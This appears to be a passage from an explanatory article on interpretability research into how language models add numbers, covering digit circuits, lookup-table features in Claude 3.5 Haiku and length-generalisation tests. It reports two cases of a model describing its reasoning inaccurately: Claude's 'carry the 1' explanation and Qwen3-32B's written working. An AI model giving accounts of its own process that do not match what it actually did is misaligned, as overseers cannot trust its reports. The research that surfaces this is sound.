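Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on the original problem and $a_i'$ its activation on the altered one. *M* measures how strongly the model prefers its answer to the original problem over its answer to the altered one. The derivative estimates how much *M* would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. Because the method uses the model's own answers, it works even when they are wrong.

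The circuit for a format consists of the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest average attribution. The English circuit shares about a quarter of its neurons with the digit circuit (an overlap of 0.145), while two random sets of this size would share about 1%. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English and Spanish. The trend in Italian was similar but not statistically significant.

De Varda and colleagues then added up the attributions of the neurons in the digit circuit for each problem, to measure how much the model relied on that circuit. This reliance predicted correct answers in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian.

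De Varda and colleagues can use a model's engagement of the digit circuit to predict its failures on word problems more confidently than its successes. A model almost always got the answer wrong when it hardly engaged the circuit. It was more likely to be right when it did engage the circuit, but it still often failed.

One possible reason is that a word problem has more steps, since the model has to convert "forty-four" into a usable number before it can add. The method measures only neurons at the last token. If the model converts a number word incorrectly, the digit circuit could be active and still add the wrong numbers.

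Activation patching supports the link between the digit circuit and the model's answers. De Varda and colleagues ran the model on the altered problem but replaced the circuit's activations with those from the original problem. The more this restored the model's preference for its original answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. The effect of patching random neurons predicted correctness much less well.

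When de Varda and colleagues used samples with equal accuracy in every format, a circuit from any of the four formats, not only digits, predicted success in the other three. They ran this test only on Llama-3.1-8B, where a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted correct answers at least as well as the circuit did, and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. The circuit is useful mainly because it points to a cause. But de Varda and colleagues identified only which neurons matter, so the shared neurons could be implementing a bag of heuristics, an orderly procedure or some mixture.

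### A lookup table that works in many contexts

In a 2025 article for the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of papers on interpretability, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two sets of features working in parallel. The first estimates that the sum is near 92. The second detects that the numbers end in 6 and 9, so the sum must end in 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was that it added the columns and carried the 1, which doesn't match what they had traced.

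The feature for "6 plus 9" is one entry in a table of one-digit sums. It also turned up in text that hardly looks like arithmetic:

- in a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6 and the model had to predict minute 45;
- in a business table, it was active where a cost of $26,880 was due to rise by about $9,000;
- in an academic citation, it was active before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because counting 36 years from 1959 gives 1995.

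When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature in the citation example with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. The features can also supply an intermediate result. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for "4 plus 5" push the model towards outputting "9", but also feed into a later step that leads to 27.

The model uses a lookup table here, but the table is general in two ways. It can cover every pair of digits, since there are only 100, unlike a multiplication grid that stops at 12×12. It also works wherever the model detects that addition is needed. The article doesn't explain how the model detects this. The tracing method, described in a companion article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't show why the model attends to the volume number rather than another number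 in the citation.

### Adding longer numbers

To add numbers of any length, a model has to know the one-digit sums, line up the digits, and pass carries from one column to the next. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* trains several models to add numbers up to a certain length, then gives them longer ones to test whether they have learned to do this.

| Model and training | Longest training numbers | Accuracy within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
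|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B, ordinary text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with extra numerical information | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The paper considers these failures consistent with a bag of heuristics, since a model that had learned the rule for addition should be able to apply it to one more digit. But the column labels in the last row, which show which digits belong together and not how to add or carry, raised accuracy on the longest numbers from 0% to 34.2%. Much of the original failure may therefore have come from misaligned digits, which would cause errors even with a perfect addition algorithm. The researchers acknowledge that tests on longer numbers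 measure both how a model represents numbers and how it adds them.

In another experiment, the prompt gave models a general rule for adding two numbers one column at a time, and they had to write down the carry and the digits of the answer so far at every step. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off, got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. The rule still helped with the 35-digit sums, since the model got only 26% of them right without it.

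However, the model mostly wasn't following the rule. Of its 90 correct answers to five-digit sums, only 24 had correct working. Across all lengths, it wrote the right carry about half the time, no better than if it had always guessed the same value. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote a 0 for every digit of the answer in its working and then gave the correct total, 96460. It must have found that total another way. Neither a correct answer nor a written algorithm is therefore good evidence that a model is using a general method.
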